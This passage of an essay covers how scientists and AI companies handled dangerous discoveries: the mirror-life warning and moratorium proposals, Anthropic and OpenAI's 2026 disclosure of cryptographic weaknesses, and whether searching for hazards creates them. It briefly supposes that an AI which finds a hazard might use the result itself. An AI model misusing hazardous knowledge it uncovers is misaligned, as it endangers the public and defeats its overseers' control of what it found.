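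Church and 37 other scientists later published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Some of them had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the risks were serious. They changed their minds after specialists in immunology, ecology, synthetic biology and other fields examined the evidence together. They could do this without a mirror bacterium because experiments had already shown that mirror proteins often fail to trigger antibody production. The discovery came largely from combining published facts, and an AI with a modest lead would be most useful for that kind of work. Such an AI might have followed up the 1992 warning decades earlier.

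Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They proposed no new limits on smaller mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on mirror cells and that two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, refused to pay for work aimed at creating them. According to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), some scientists would stop the work earlier, before anyone builds mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments,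 which could prepare the way for regulation.

The restraint seems to have held so far. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimated in November that scientists might be able to do so in ten to thirty years. But research continues on mirror molecules and on building ordinary cells from scratch, and together they could make a mirror organism easier to build. Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* argues that self-restraint isn't enough without lasting policy, because nobody could reliably stop a determined bad actor once the technology existed.

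Giving up mirror bacteria was relatively easy because the work was at an early stage and chemists can make the most useful mirror molecules without a living cell. A laboratory that had spent billions of dollars on a collider would find it much harder to stop. The biologists could also publish their warning fairly safely, because the idea was decades old and anyone who wanted to misuse it still faced years of difficult work. Publishing an easy way to start a runaway physical process would be far more dangerous.

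### How AI companies handled weaknesses in cryptography

In July 2026, Anthropic published attacks it had found on HAWK and a weakened version of AES, explaining that neither affected any system in use. Just over four months later, it handled a more serious discovery very differently.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so they resemble a hidden hazard more closely than an ordinary software bug does. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

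Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret. They began strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency announced on December 2 that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems currently in use.

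The public could act on this announcement without knowing the details. Newer methods, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to these methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Nobody can change the laws of physics, so if an AI discovered a runaway reaction that was cheap to start, people could protect themselves only by making sure that nobody started it. Governments might have to restrict certain materials or equipment without saying why, and the restrictions could reveal where to look. Any government that learned the details would also know enough to threaten others with the reaction.

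Secrecy might not last long either. Two companies found weaknesses in cryptography separately, so a third might do the same. The announcement may even help the third company by confirming that there are weaknesses to find and that the new standards are not affected. That risk was probably worth taking to get people to upgrade their systems, because upgrading solves the problem. A similar hint about a physical hazard might help attackers more than defenders.

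### Whether looking for hazards creates them

A search for hidden hazards could produce the knowledge it was meant to guard against. Someone might steal the results, or the AI that did the search might use them. If Nielsen is right that civilizations never find most possible technologies, some recipes for ruin would stay hidden forever unless somebody searched for them.

Anthropic and OpenAI defend their searches by arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This argument is good when applied to cryptography, where many people are already looking for weaknesses and defenders can switch to a stronger scheme. It is weaker when applied to an obscure physical reaction that nobody else is studying.

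Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody else will discover an effect, and a 50 per cent chance that the discovery will then lead to disaster. Not searching for the effect therefore carries a 0.5 per cent risk of disaster. Even if finding it first would remove that risk, the search would increase the overall risk if it had more than a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster itself, through a leak or misuse. If somebody else was almost certain to find the effect, the search could be worthwhile even with a much higher chance of causing a disaster.

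Asking an AI to check an experiment that a laboratory already plans to run is easier to justify than asking it to search openly for new effects. The laboratory will create any dangerous conditions whether or not anyone checks for them, so ignorance offers no protection. A request to find any process that could destroy the Earth might lead the AI to one that nobody would otherwise have triggered. Laboratories could therefore limit the AI to specific planned experiments and decide in advance who would see the answer.
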